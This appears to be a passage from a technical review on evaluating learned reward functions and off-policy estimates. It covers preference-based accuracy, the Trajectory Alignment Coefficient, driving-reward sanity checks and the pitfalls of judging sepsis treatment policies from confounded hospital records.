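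Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use STARC to study how far a wrong assumption about human behaviour can distort a reward learned from that behaviour. Because their work is mathematical, it can assume a true reward even though none is available in practice. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) draws on EPIC to learn robot rewards from camera images. In their 2025 survey, Yu and colleagues recommend using reward distances to evaluate learned rewards without training a policy when the data contain true rewards.

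*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward as a program, trains a policy on it and revises the program. Later revisions brought smaller gains, probably because the models mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms, and the paper cites an analysis of EPIC distances as further evidence. Using EPIC this way does not require the true reward, because it only measures how much a reward changed.

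The same work illustrates the danger of measuring distance from a faulty reference. People wrote the reference rewards for its benchmarks, including one for making a simulated humanoid walk. Scripted policies that hopped facing backwards or rocked in place earned about as much reference reward as high-scoring trained policies. A learned reward at distance zero from such a reference would have the same fault.

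## Testing the reward against human judgement

People can see that a humanoid hopping backwards isn't walking properly, even if they wrote a reward that gives it a high score. Evaluators can use this ability to test a learned reward. They show recorded or simulated runs to someone who knows the task, ask which are better, and compare the answers with the reward's scores. They don't need to write down the true reward or run a trial that could do harm, such as giving a patient an untested dose.

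*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) describes reward design as a collaboration between an expert who knows the task and an engineer who knows reinforcement learning. The expert usually can't write a reward function but can express preferences. An intensive-care doctor may not know how many points to deduct for a litre of unnecessary fluid, but can tell from two patients' charts which one received too much.

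### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

The simplest check uses comparisons that were not used to fit the reward. The evaluator counts how often the learned reward gives the higher return to the run the person preferred. If it does so in 160 of 200 pairs, its accuracy is 80%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

A related measure, the log-likelihood, also accounts for confidence. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of two points means an 88% chance that the person prefers the leading run. The pair contributes ln 0.88, or −0.13, if the person does prefer that run, and ln 0.12, or −2.1, if they prefer the other. A wrong prediction from a near tie would contribute only about −0.7.

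In *Do we use the Right Measure?*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) review how researchers in human-robot interaction evaluate learned rewards. Wilde and Alonso-Mora consider these two measures suitable for studies with real users, because the evaluator needs only the users' choices, not their true reward. But they call the measures indirect and note that the results depend on which pairs are in the test set.

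Suppose 180 of 200 pairs compare a patient who recovered with one who died, and the other 20 compare two survivors, one of whom received far too much fluid. A reward that scores only survival gets the first 180 right. If the evaluator breaks ties at random, the reward also gets about 10 of the other 20 right, for an accuracy of about 95%. It would still be useless for deciding how much fluid to give a patient who will survive either way.

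Developers of language models use the same kind of test. Their reward models score written answers, so each test question has a prompt and several possible answers. Most questions in RewardBench 2, a benchmark that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues published in 2025, have four answers, one of them right, and the reward model has to give that one the highest score. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time, compared with 50% when there are two answers. If a model ranked the right answer above each wrong one 90% of the time, and these comparisons were independent, it would get 0.9³, or 73%, of the four-answer questions right.

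The questions cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, following precise instructions and staying on topic. Another group of questions, each with several equally good answers, tests whether the model prefers all of them to the bad ones without strongly favouring one good answer over another. Most of the prompts are new ones from real users, because developers may already have trained their models on prompts from older tests. Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the first RewardBench. For some subjects, programs or other language models decide which answers are right, so human judgement plays a smaller part than the format suggests. The test also doesn't directly measure whether a high-scoring model would produce a good policy when used for training.

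### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues propose a measure that also handles rankings and ties. The person ranks a set of runs, or compares some of the possible pairs, and the evaluator checks how the reward orders each pair. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

where P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person order the same way, and Q the number that they order in opposite ways. X₀ counts the pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y₀ those that tie only for the person. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

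In their example, a self-driving car can arrive safely, stay parked, crash, or take a gamble with a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing. The gamble has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

| Outcome | Return | Reward's rank | Person's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives safely | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crashes | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Four outcomes make six pairs. The reward ranks five of them as the person does and reverses the sixth, which compares the gamble with staying parked. The coefficient is therefore (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. When there are no ties, the coefficient is always twice the accuracy minus one, and the accuracy here is 5/6, or 83%.

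The coefficient doesn't measure how serious the disagreement is. A reward that put parking above arriving safely, but ranked everything else as the person did, would also get 0.67. A car trained on that reward would stay parked, which is useless but safe, whereas one trained on the reward in the table would accept a 10% chance of a crash. *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically Ranked Policy Alignment* makes a different criticism, that some existing measures don't make fine-grained use of the available supervision, and proposes another coefficient that also works without a true reward.

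Shaping or rescaling the reward does not change the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, as long as the runs in each pair start from the same state or the same distribution of states. A hospital would therefore have to compare patients who arrived in similar condition.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose a reward, using 11 participants with experience of reinforcement learning. The task was set on a four-by-four grid where an agent has to find food and water. In each round, participants saw two reward functions and an expert's ranking of 12 runs, and chose the reward they thought matched the ranking better. They picked the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% when they also saw a plot of the rankings.

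In place of a real expert's ranking, the researchers ranked the runs by the task's own score, which was how long the agent went without hunger. The study therefore shows that people can use the coefficient, but not that a real expert's ranking would lead to the right reward.

For *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), one of the researchers watched 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, and picked the better clip in each. Eleven other practitioners then adjusted the eight weights of a reward function to match these preferences. All eleven could see the returns their weights gave both clips in a pair, and six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad in 63% of runs, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, but the standard errors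 were 18 and 20 percentage points, so its size is very uncertain.

The five people without the coefficient also checked their rewards against human judgement, and most of their policies' landings still failed. They had the right comparisons, but they needed a convenient summary of how well each set of weights fitted.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* uses the coefficient as a benchmark score. Its method avoids real runs by collecting preferences between imagined ones. For a pandemic, a language model first proposes features such as the number of critically ill patients and the strictness of the lockdown. The method then generates made-up totals for these features and collects preferences between the resulting outcomes, for example few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown or more cases under looser rules. In the experiments, these preferences came from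 either a known true reward or a language model, never from a person.

In a simulated insulin task whose true reward prioritizes health, the method's reward had a coefficient of 0.85 when a language model answered from a realistic description of the goals. A reward that a language model wrote directly from the same description had a coefficient of 0.27. In one of the traffic tests, the directly written reward had the higher coefficient, at 0.27, while the method's reward had one of about zero.

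These scores come from ranking 500 simulated runs by the true reward, which gives 124,750 pairs, far more than any doctor could compare. The runs all came from policies still being trained on the true reward, so they may not include the behaviour that a faulty reward would encourage. In PointMaze, such runs might seldom reach the false peak in Mirage. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues recommend a varied set of runs for this reason, and they took theirs from policies partly trained on different rewards. In their grid task, 12 runs gave coefficients that correlated closely with those from 1,200, but the task has 16 squares, which makes it a best case for such a small sample.

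### Assuming that the expert's run is best

Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *PROF*, need no rankings from the expert, only a recording of one good run. They have a language model write several reward functions as programs, then choose among them on two assumptions. A good reward should rank the expert's run at least as high as other recorded runs, and higher than copies of the expert's run with random noise in the observations and actions. The score for a reward is

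½ × (share of recorded runs with returns at or below λ + share of noisy copies with returns below λ)

where λ is the expert's return plus a small tolerance. If 95% of the recorded runs and 90% of the noisy copies fall below it, the score is 0.925. The last step of each copy stays unchanged, because noise there could turn a success into a failure or the reverse. The language model then compares the best reward with the worst and tries to improve the best one.

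On D4RL, a collection of recorded runs for testing offline reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues report results that match or beat those of recent methods on many datasets. The score takes little compute and needs no training, so it is useful for discarding bad candidates. But the only human judgement it uses is the choice of the expert's run, so a reward function can get a perfect score even if it assigns the wrong values to everything the expert avoided.

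Hospital records would also break both assumptions. A very sick patient may die despite excellent treatment, while a mildly ill one survives mediocre treatment. A reward that correctly values survival ranks the mildly ill patient's stay higher, which counts against the reward in the score. Adding noise to a chart can make the recorded blood pressure jump for no reason or stay flat after a large dose of vasopressor. A learned reward may assign arbitrary values to such impossible charts, and EPIC has the same problem with impossible transitions.

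### Clinicians reading simulated patients' charts

Comparisons and rankings reduce an expert's opinion to a few choices. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) instead read individual cases closely with a clinician's help. Using records of 20,090 intensive-care stays, they reproduced a sepsis controller published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. Its hand-written reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The controller also included a model of how patients respond to treatment, so the researchers could simulate the course it predicted for a patient treated as the controller recommended.

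They looked for suspicious cases by finding states in which the controller recommended much more aggressive treatment than usual, with doses that clinicians had given there at most 1% of the time. Separately, they looked for patients who did much better in the simulations than in reality. They then compared five simulated courses for each selected patient with the real course and the doctors' notes.

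One patient was recovering well from heart surgery. Clinicians usually gave patients in her state about 30 millilitres of fluid and no vasopressor. The controller recommended 848 millilitres and a vasopressor, which would probably have increased her risk of fluid in the lungs. In most of the simulations, she left intensive care while still on vasopressors, whereas doctors would wean a patient off them and watch for problems first.

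The other patient had advanced lung cancer and died. In all five simulations, he was alive after 90 days, and two of them ended after the first four hours. Fluids and vasopressors could not have cured his cancer, and the controller's data may not have included the diagnosis.

These cases led Ji and colleagues to look for causes in the full data. Among patients in the same state as the first patient, only six had received the aggressive dose the controller preferred, and all six survived. Of the 161 who received the usual treatment, 148 (92%) survived. If the aggressive dose made no difference, all six would still survive about 60% of the time, so their survival is almost no evidence that the dose is better, but the controller did not account for the sample size.

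The early discharges came partly from how the original controller's developers prepared the records. They cut off each stay after 20 steps and added the 90-day outcome straight afterwards, as if the patient had left then. The model learned from this that critically ill patients often leave suddenly. In 53% of simulated discharges that led to survival, the patient was still on vasopressors at the end, compared with 5% in the training records.

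Numerical estimates alone might not have revealed these faults, especially as giving no drugs scores highly in some estimates from records. But most of the faults were in the data or the patient model, and only one possible fault concerned the reward. The second patient's doctors may have been aiming for his comfort, while the controller was still maximising his chance of survival. A learned reward could have the same fault, and a clinician who read the notes could notice it.

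Close reading doesn't produce an error rate, because the researchers deliberately chose the strangest cases. Two sensible-looking cases wouldn't have shown that the controller was safe, either. The method is useful for raising suspicions, which Ji and colleagues then tested on thousands of records.

### Crashing, parking and arriving

In driving, evaluators can often test a reward with a few imagined trips. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, propose eight sanity checks. One compares how the reward ranks outcomes with judgements that practically everyone shares, such as that parking is better than crashing. Another finds the crash risk at which driving and a safe alternative have the same expected reward, then compares it with the risk that people accept.

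With the returns in the table above, 10 for arriving, 0 for parking and −50 for crashing, a crash probability q makes driving and parking equally good when

10(1 − q) − 50q = 0, so q = 1/6

The reward therefore ranks driving above parking even if nearly one trip in six ends in a crash. The American crash rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, is about one crash in 53,000 ten-mile trips. For the reward to rank parking higher whenever the risk is above that rate, the penalty for a crash would have to be about 526,000 points instead of 50. Few people would guess such a number, but most can easily tell that one crash in six trips is too many.

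Knox and colleagues applied the checks to reward functions from 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. Most of the functions failed the first three checks, and in some tests all of them did. The first check is for rewards that encourage a way of driving instead of measuring its results, unless there is good reason to think the encouragement harmless. In 13 of the 19 publications, Knox and colleagues found rewards for habits such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

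Engineers wrote these rewards by hand, but evaluators can score the same imagined trips with a learned reward. Some of the other checks are harder to apply to learned rewards. For example, an engineer can check whether a handwritten reward leaves out something that people care about by reading the terms of its formula, but a neural network has no such list of terms.

### Making a reward easier to read

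Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, make rewards easier to read by changing their shaping. Since shaping preserves the best policy, an evaluator can search for a potential Φ that turns the learned reward into a simpler equivalent, such as one with most scores close to zero, and then inspect that version.

In the two-state example from the discussion of EPIC, the shaped reward gives 0, 2, −2 and 0 to the four transitions, so leaving state 1 seems to deserve a penalty. Adding shaping with a potential of −2 for state 1 changes these rewards to 0, 1, 0 and 1. Their absolute values now add up to 2 instead of 4, and it is easier to see that the reward is just for arriving in state 1.

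Jenner and Gleave tried this on grids. In one, the original reward was 1 on a goal square and 0 elsewhere. They disguised it with several kinds of shaping, including random shaping, and their method recovered something close to the original. They acknowledge that grids are unrealistic but chose them because a person can see the whole reward at once. A sepsis reward depends on 48 variables and a pair of doses, so a doctor could look only at slices of it, such as how the reward changes with blood pressure while everything else stays fixed.

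### A driving test for rewards

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) study whether a short test can verify that an agent's behaviour agrees with a person's values, without observing the agent in every situation. They look for the smallest set of questions that would be enough.

A few questions may be enough, as an invented case shows. Suppose a reward has only two terms, one for saving a life and one for each extra day in intensive care, and a doctor accepts any exchange rate between 100 and 200 days per life. Two questions test whether the learned reward is acceptable. It should score saving one life higher than avoiding 99 extra days, and avoiding 201 extra days higher than saving one life. A reward that passes both has a rate between 99 and 201, whichever hospital uses it. Brown and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a test with a fixed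 number of questions can verify agreement across infinitely many environments.

The short test works here because the evaluator knows that the reward has only these two terms. With a neural network, the evaluator can infer almost nothing about the answer to a third question from good answers to two others. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024), a dissertation that reviews this work, notes that exact verification involves sampling the policy in every possible state, which is often impossible in tasks such as driving. Brown and colleagues therefore also propose approximate tests, which they tried on grids and in a simulated driving task. Such a test may expose a bad reward, but passing it is weaker evidence than a proof.

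### Inconsistent raters

People make mistakes and contradict themselves, so a reward that disagrees with them may be right. If raters pick the wrong run 20% of the time, even the true reward will have an accuracy of only about 80%, or a coefficient of 0.6.

Random mistakes matter less for choosing between rewards. Muslimani, Du and colleagues train rewards with a smooth version of their coefficient. They prove that as this version approaches the coefficient itself, errors in the answers don't change which reward comes out best, as long as each pair is more likely to get the right answer than the wrong one. If 70 of 100 raters prefer run A to run B, a reward that ranks A higher disagrees with 30 of them, and one that ranks B higher disagrees with 70. The guarantee holds on average over unlimited data, so a small sample can still favour the wrong reward. The usual method of fitting rewards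 to preferences has no such guarantee.

Collecting more ratings doesn't help if most raters make the same mistake. If doctors generally underestimate the harm of excess fluid, a majority vote will confirm a reward that does the same. Some disagreement comes from differing interests rather than mistakes. Knox and colleagues list passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators among the people with a stake in how a car drives, and more data won't make their interests identical.

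People may also be answering a different question from the one the evaluator intended. Yu and colleagues describe models in which people compare runs by how close the decisions came to the best available ones, instead of by the total reward. Suppose one patient is desperately ill, gets perfect treatment and remains unstable, while another is mildly ill, gets careless treatment and recovers. A doctor judging the decisions will prefer the first run, but a reward based on the patient's condition will score the second higher. The evaluator would count this as an error in the reward, although the doctor may be right about the decisions and the reward may be an accurate measure of the patients' condition. Giving people clear instructions and comparing runs with similar starting conditions reduces the problem.

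### Harm that raters don't see

Short clips can hide late harm. Four hours of a high vasopressor dose may look like a success because the patient's blood pressure rises, even if the drug is damaging tissue that fails two days later. Evaluators can show whole stays instead. Tan and colleagues' grades, for example, use discharge summaries, which cover the whole stay, and records of later deaths or kidney failure would add what happened after discharge. These approaches work for treatment that clinicians have given, but a new policy's simulated patients show late harm only if the simulator predicts it. Ji and colleagues' cancer patient shows how badly such a prediction can go wrong.

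A random sample may also contain no dangerous cases. If a danger arises in 1 run in 1,000, a test with 200 pairs of runs has about a 33% chance of including it. Even if it appears once, a reward that ranks that pair wrongly loses only half a percentage point of accuracy.

Evaluators can add dangerous cases on purpose, since judging an imagined crash harms nobody. Ji and colleagues do this by searching for extreme recommendations, and Knox and colleagues do it with imagined trips. However, evaluators have to know where to look, and a test set weighted toward dangerous cases no longer shows how often the reward will be wrong in ordinary use. It is better to report accuracy on a random sample and separately list the dangerous cases where the reward was wrong.

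### From one task to another

Even if people's answers identified their values almost exactly, the resulting behaviour could still disappoint them. Wilde and Alonso-Mora show this with a simulated robot that trades a short path against a smooth one. A user gives the two equal weight, so an estimate of 0.4 and 0.6 is as close to the user's weights as one of 0.6 and 0.4. In one task, the first estimate leads to a return of −5.92 and the second to −6.36, when the best possible is −5.84. In another task with a different goal, the first leads to −3.56 and the second to −3.39, which is the best possible.

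Wilde and Alonso-Mora repeated the comparison on three planning problems, with randomly chosen users and estimates of their reward weights. The average correlation between how close an estimate was to the user's weights and how much reward it earned was between 0.41 and 0.45. The correlation between the reward earned in one task and in another was 0.44 for navigation, 0.48 for driving and 0.80 for a robot serving drinks. The estimates did not come from a learning method, and the researchers say their simple problems leave it unclear how severe the effect is in real settings.

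The result matters for human judgement because people usually approve the behaviour they see in a particular task. If doctors approve simulated courses of treatment for patients at one hospital, the same reward may lead to treatment they would reject at another hospital where patients arrive later or sicker. Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest testing on several tasks, perhaps choosing the hardest. Each additional task takes more of the experts' time, and in medicine it also requires a simulator or a set of records that fits the new patients.

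## Do the records support the estimate?

Pinterest's evaluators knew the probability of every recorded action because they had set it. Hospital evaluators don't know these probabilities, because clinicians chose the recorded treatments for their own reasons. Defenders of off-policy evaluation say such records are good enough if they are detailed and the evaluator chooses assumptions carefully. Critics accept the mathematics but say that records from safety-critical work rarely meet those assumptions.

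### Treatments that nobody gave

Suppose that 80% of patients are mildly ill and 20% are severely ill. Clinicians give vasopressors to half of the mildly ill and all of the severely ill. The survival rate is 95% among the mildly ill, with or without the drugs, and 60% among the severely ill. Under usual care, therefore, 88% of all patients survive.

A target policy never gives vasopressors, but every severely ill patient in the records received them, so the policy's true survival rate could be anything from 76% to 96%. Ordinary importance sampling gives 76%, as if all the severely ill had died, because missing records add nothing to the sum. Weighted importance sampling gives 95%, because it averages only over patients whose treatment matches the policy, all of whom are mildly ill. If 10% of the severely ill would survive without the drugs, the policy would save 78% of patients. A hospital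 that trusted the weighted estimate would then lose ten more patients in every 100.

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) studies the extreme case, in which the behaviour policy always takes the same action in the same situation, and reports that existing estimators "fail drastically" there. A hospital that followed a strict protocol would produce medical records of this kind.

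Predicting the return with a regression doesn't solve the problem. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, cite earlier work in which Q-functions overestimated the return of unseen actions, even when an optimal policy had produced the records. Training makes this worse because it selects the dose with the highest predicted return. If the regression has to guess the returns of a dozen untried doses, training will tend to pick one whose return it has overestimated.

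### Reasons that nobody wrote down

Hidden confounding occurs when an unrecorded factor influences both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose half of patients are frail, which clinicians can see but don't record. They give a high dose to 80% of frail patients and 20% of robust ones, and a low dose to the rest.

| Dose | Frail patients who survive | Robust patients who survive | Survival if everyone received it | Survival in the records |
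|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 90% | 70% | 58% |
| Low | 40% | 80% | 60% | 72% |

The high dose is 10 points better for both kinds of patient, but it looks 14 points worse in the records because most of the people who received it were frail. Importance weights don't correct this, because the evaluator sees that clinicians gave each dose half the time and so gives every record a weight of 2. The estimates remain 58% and 72%.

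A medical review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, notes that reinforcement learning models for sepsis assume no unmeasured confounding, "which is rarely true". Its example is clinicians' overall impression of a patient, which affects treatment but never enters the record. Statistics can't settle whether such a factor is missing, so someone who knows the disease and the ward has to judge.

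### Misjudging how clinicians chose

Even with complete records, the evaluator has to estimate how likely clinicians were to give each dose. This usually means grouping similar patients, and the groups may be too broad.

Suppose half the patients in a group are mildly ill and half are severely ill, and the target policy always gives the same dose. At each step, clinicians give that dose to 90% of the mildly ill and 50% of the severely ill. Under the target policy, 90% of the mildly ill and 50% of the severely ill would survive, or 70% overall. After 10 steps, about 35% of the mildly ill have received the policy's dose every time, compared with 0.1% of the severely ill. An evaluator who assumes that clinicians were equally likely to give the dose to every patient weights all these patients equally and estimates survival at about 90%. With the correct probabilities, each severely ill patient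 whose treatment matched the policy would count about 357 times as much as a mildly ill one.

Riachi and colleagues warn that errors in the estimated behaviour policy also bias doubly robust estimates. Accurate outcome predictions can offset those errors, but predictions based on the same broad groups will tend to favour the same patients.

### What more records would change

With 10,000 records, the estimate for the high dose in the frailty example would be 58%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. A million records would shrink the margin to about 0.14 points, but the estimate would still be 58% when the true figure is 70%. Similarly, a million records from a hospital that always treats the severely ill would still include no untreated patients who were severely ill.

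A larger sample lets the evaluator use narrower groups, which helps if the records include what distinguishes the patients. The larger sample makes no difference if the evaluator keeps the same broad groups.

Different records can help more. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* mentions a method that combines data from several hospitals or countries, since one may use treatments that another avoids, but says such data are rarely available. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) instead examines how a recommendation service should choose its actions now so that it can use the resulting data to evaluate policies it may not have thought of yet. A hospital has less freedom to choose its actions for this purpose, but it could start recording frailty or randomise a few decisions.

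### Nineteen thousand patients, twenty-five matches

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) met all of these difficulties in real sepsis records. They used 19,275 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays in Boston. The records had 47 features, summarised every four hours, and the treatments were the same 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses that Tan and colleagues used. Stays lasted 13 steps on average and 20 at most. The reward came only at the end, and was +100 for survival and −100 for death.

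The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with the worst organ failure. Clinicians had treated most of these patients aggressively, and many had died anyway. The records had no comparable patients who went untreated, so the algorithm could learn that aggressive treatment often ended in death, but not whether withholding it was worse. Riachi and colleagues describe how the reward can add to this problem. In an earlier sepsis study, the reward deducted points for organ failure, so aggressive treatment scored low partly because the patients receiving it were so ill.

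Another policy could decide only whether to put a patient on a ventilator, and it chose ventilation noticeably more often than clinicians did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only treatment it could choose. The overuse disappeared when Gottesman and colleagues let the policy choose fluids and vasopressors as well.

The recommendations also depended on how the researchers grouped the patients' measurements. They sorted the measurements into 100 groups with a standard clustering algorithm, learned a policy, and repeated the process from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%.

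The evaluation used 750 groups and 50 random splits of the patients, each with 80% for training and the remaining 3,855 for testing. Unweighted importance sampling gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. A learned model of the patients gave much steadier values, but they were implausibly high. It valued the learned policy at about 70 and the clinicians' at about 30. With a discount factor of 0.95 and stays of 13 steps, a policy under which nobody died would be worth only about 50. A value of 70 would require no deaths and stays about half as long.

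On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had received the learned policy's doses throughout. Even if they had been typical, a survival rate of 80% estimated from 25 patients would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. They weren't typical, since their stays averaged 3.7 steps instead of 13. Gottesman and colleagues also tried the policy that always gives the clinicians' most common dose for the patient's group, which is the closest a policy with fixed choices can get to usual practice. It matched 167 patients, whose stays averaged 6 steps.

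The learned policy appeared better than the clinicians' under weighted doubly robust estimation, but showed no clear advantage under weighted per-decision importance sampling, which doesn't use a model of the patients. The latter method gave the highest value to a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors. The patients who match that policy mostly needed no treatment, as in the example where weighted importance sampling gave 95%.

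### A simpler check with the same fault

Some researchers avoid importance weights and compare each patient's dose with the dose a policy recommends. If mortality is lowest where the two agree, they take this as support for the policy. Tan and colleagues make a broadly similar comparison, although they claim only an association.

Gottesman and colleagues drew such a graph for their learned policy and found the expected U shape, with the fewest deaths where the doses given matched the policy's. They then drew the graph for a policy that picks doses at random and for one that never treats anyone. Both graphs had the same U shape, and for vasopressors all three were indistinguishable.

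The never-treat graph simply shows that sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often. The other policies' graphs resemble it because of how the researchers divided the doses into ranges. Each range contained a quarter of the doses given, and a few doses were very large, so the typical dose in every range but the top one was close to zero on the graph's scale. A policy's graph was therefore almost the same as the never-treat graph unless the policy recommended the top range.

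### What Gottesman and colleagues advise

They argue against abandoning the records, which they compare to telling a clinician to learn only from personal experience and never from colleagues. This is a strong argument for off-policy evaluation in medicine, because patients have already faced the risks of the treatments on record.

Gottesman and colleagues recommend evaluating only treatments that clinicians have given often enough, and policies that stay close to clinicians' practice. Evaluators should inspect the importance weights and report how many patients support each estimate. A policy that offers several acceptable doses instead of one will match more records and leaves the final choice to a doctor. Clinicians should check that the patient description includes whatever guides their decisions. Gottesman and colleagues also suggest more modest goals, such as identifying which of the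 treatments already in use worked best, or proposing small changes worth exploring.

This advice limits which learned rewards can be checked. The records may be enough to evaluate a policy if its reward leads to treatment close to what clinicians already give. But when a reward leads to treatment they seldom give, perhaps because it captures something they overlook, the records contain little evidence about whether that treatment works.

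### The AI Clinician

The best-known sepsis policy is the AI Clinician, which Ji and colleagues later reproduced. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues reported that the value of its treatments was on average "reliably higher" than that of human clinicians. In a separate group of patients, mortality was lowest when clinicians' doses matched its recommendations. Komorowski, Celi and their colleague Faisal also co-wrote the warnings with Gottesman, so they knew the difficulties well.

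The policy came from 17,083 patients in MIMIC-III, sorted into 750 states. According to Riachi and colleagues, the developers sorted the patients in 500 ways, learned a policy from each, and kept the one with the highest 95% lower bound under weighted importance sampling. Choosing the highest of 500 bounds tends to select one that is too high by chance.

Checking the chosen policy on separate patients guards well against luck but not against confounding, because clinicians also chose the treatments in the second group, probably for similar unrecorded reasons. The low mortality among patients whose doses matched the policy's is also hard to interpret, since Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for random doses and for no treatment.

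Ji and colleagues point out, citing the AI Clinician study itself among their sources, that a "zero-drug" policy can score well against current practice under the methods researchers use to justify learned policies. A high score is weak evidence for the AI Clinician's recommendations, because a policy that would withhold vasopressors from patients in septic shock can get one too. This doesn't prove that the recommendations are bad. Ji and colleagues also found 15 states in which the AI Clinician recommended doses that clinicians had given at most 1% of the time.

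Jeter and colleagues published a critique of the AI Clinician online in 2019. The system's developers replied with more detail about their method in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). Later, in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues defined four clinical hazards in treating sepsis and assessed the AI Clinician's safety against them. Another later study, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, used 24 patient scenarios to examine how the system's advice affects what doctors prescribe.

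Neither of these is a trial of whether patients do better when doctors follow the advice, and no such trial appears to have been published. This is common in the field. *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a review of precision medicine in critical care, says most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation.

Learned rewards still require such evidence. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) uses inverse reinforcement learning to build a sepsis reward that includes causes of death and indicators from treatment guidelines. It then proposes a new off-policy evaluation method to judge the resulting policies, so its evidence also depends on what the records contain.

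### Which estimators fail in controlled tests

In a simulator, researchers can run the target policy to measure its true value and then check how close each estimator came. *RoboFQE* (Deng, Shin and colleagues, 2026) cites two benchmarks of this kind, by Voloshin and colleagues (2021) and Fu and colleagues (2021). Fitted Q evaluation was among the most accurate methods in both. Most of this work used tasks with short numerical descriptions of the state, or simple images from games and grids.

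Deng and colleagues tested fitted Q evaluation on robots that work from camera images. They compared it with world models, which generate video of what the robot would see if it followed the policy. They used 750 recorded runs for each of four sets of simulated tasks. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the policy's true value.

| Task set | Maximum steps | Fitted Q evaluation | Best world model |
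|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 220 | 3.4% | 8.4% |
| Object | 280 | 4.6% | 7.6% |
| Goal | 300 | 2.3% | 8.0% |
| Long | 520 | 5.6% | 54.4% |

A world model generates each stretch of video from the previous one, so its errors build up in long tasks. A simulated patient has the same weakness, but fitted Q evaluation never generates a run.

However, the records in this test were unusually helpful. The target policies had learned by imitating human demonstrations, and the evaluators had the same kind of demonstrations in their data. In another test, the robot had to complete five tasks in a row, and fewer records covered the later ones. The estimated chance of completing the first task was 95%, close to the true 96%, but the estimate for completing all five was 54% when the true figure was 76%. Evaluators can't assume that sparse records will make an estimate too cautious. They made this policy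 look worse than it was, but in the sepsis study they helped untreated patients look safe.

The estimates also depended on how well the Q-function could extract information from the images. When Deng and colleagues replaced a large pretrained vision model with a smaller network trained from scratch, the error on the longest tasks rose from 5.6% to 32%.

### Good features may not be enough

Even an ideal description of the state does not solve the problem in the worst case, as Wang, Foster and Kakade proved in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (2020). They assume that the evaluator has measurements of the state, called features, whose weighted sum gives the exact Q-function of every policy, and that the records vary well in all of these features. In some tasks, the number of records that any method needs still grows exponentially with the number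 of steps.

Fitted Q evaluation works backwards from the end of the stay, and its errors can grow with each step. Suppose it predicts the return in proportion to a severity score, and the target policy leads to scores that are 20% higher at each step. An error in the predicted return per point of severity then becomes 20% larger with each earlier step. After 18 steps, it is about 27 times its original size. Random errors shrink with the square root of the number of records, so compensating for this growth would take about 700 times as many records.

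Kallus and Uehara's more favourable result for Markov processes is consistent with the proof because they assume that no combination of state and action is much more frequent under the target policy than in the records, which is a stricter condition than variety in the features. Wang, Foster and Kakade likewise say that evaluation becomes feasible when the target policy stays close to the records, or under much stronger assumptions about the features. Gottesman and colleagues also recommend staying close to the records, for practical reasons.

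### Putting limits on hidden confounding

An evaluator who suspects hidden confounding can ask how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. In the frailty example, clinicians gave the high dose half the time. Suppose that what they saw at the bedside could shift this probability to anywhere from 40% to 60% for any one patient. Each record's true weight would then be between 1.67 and 2.5 instead of exactly 2.

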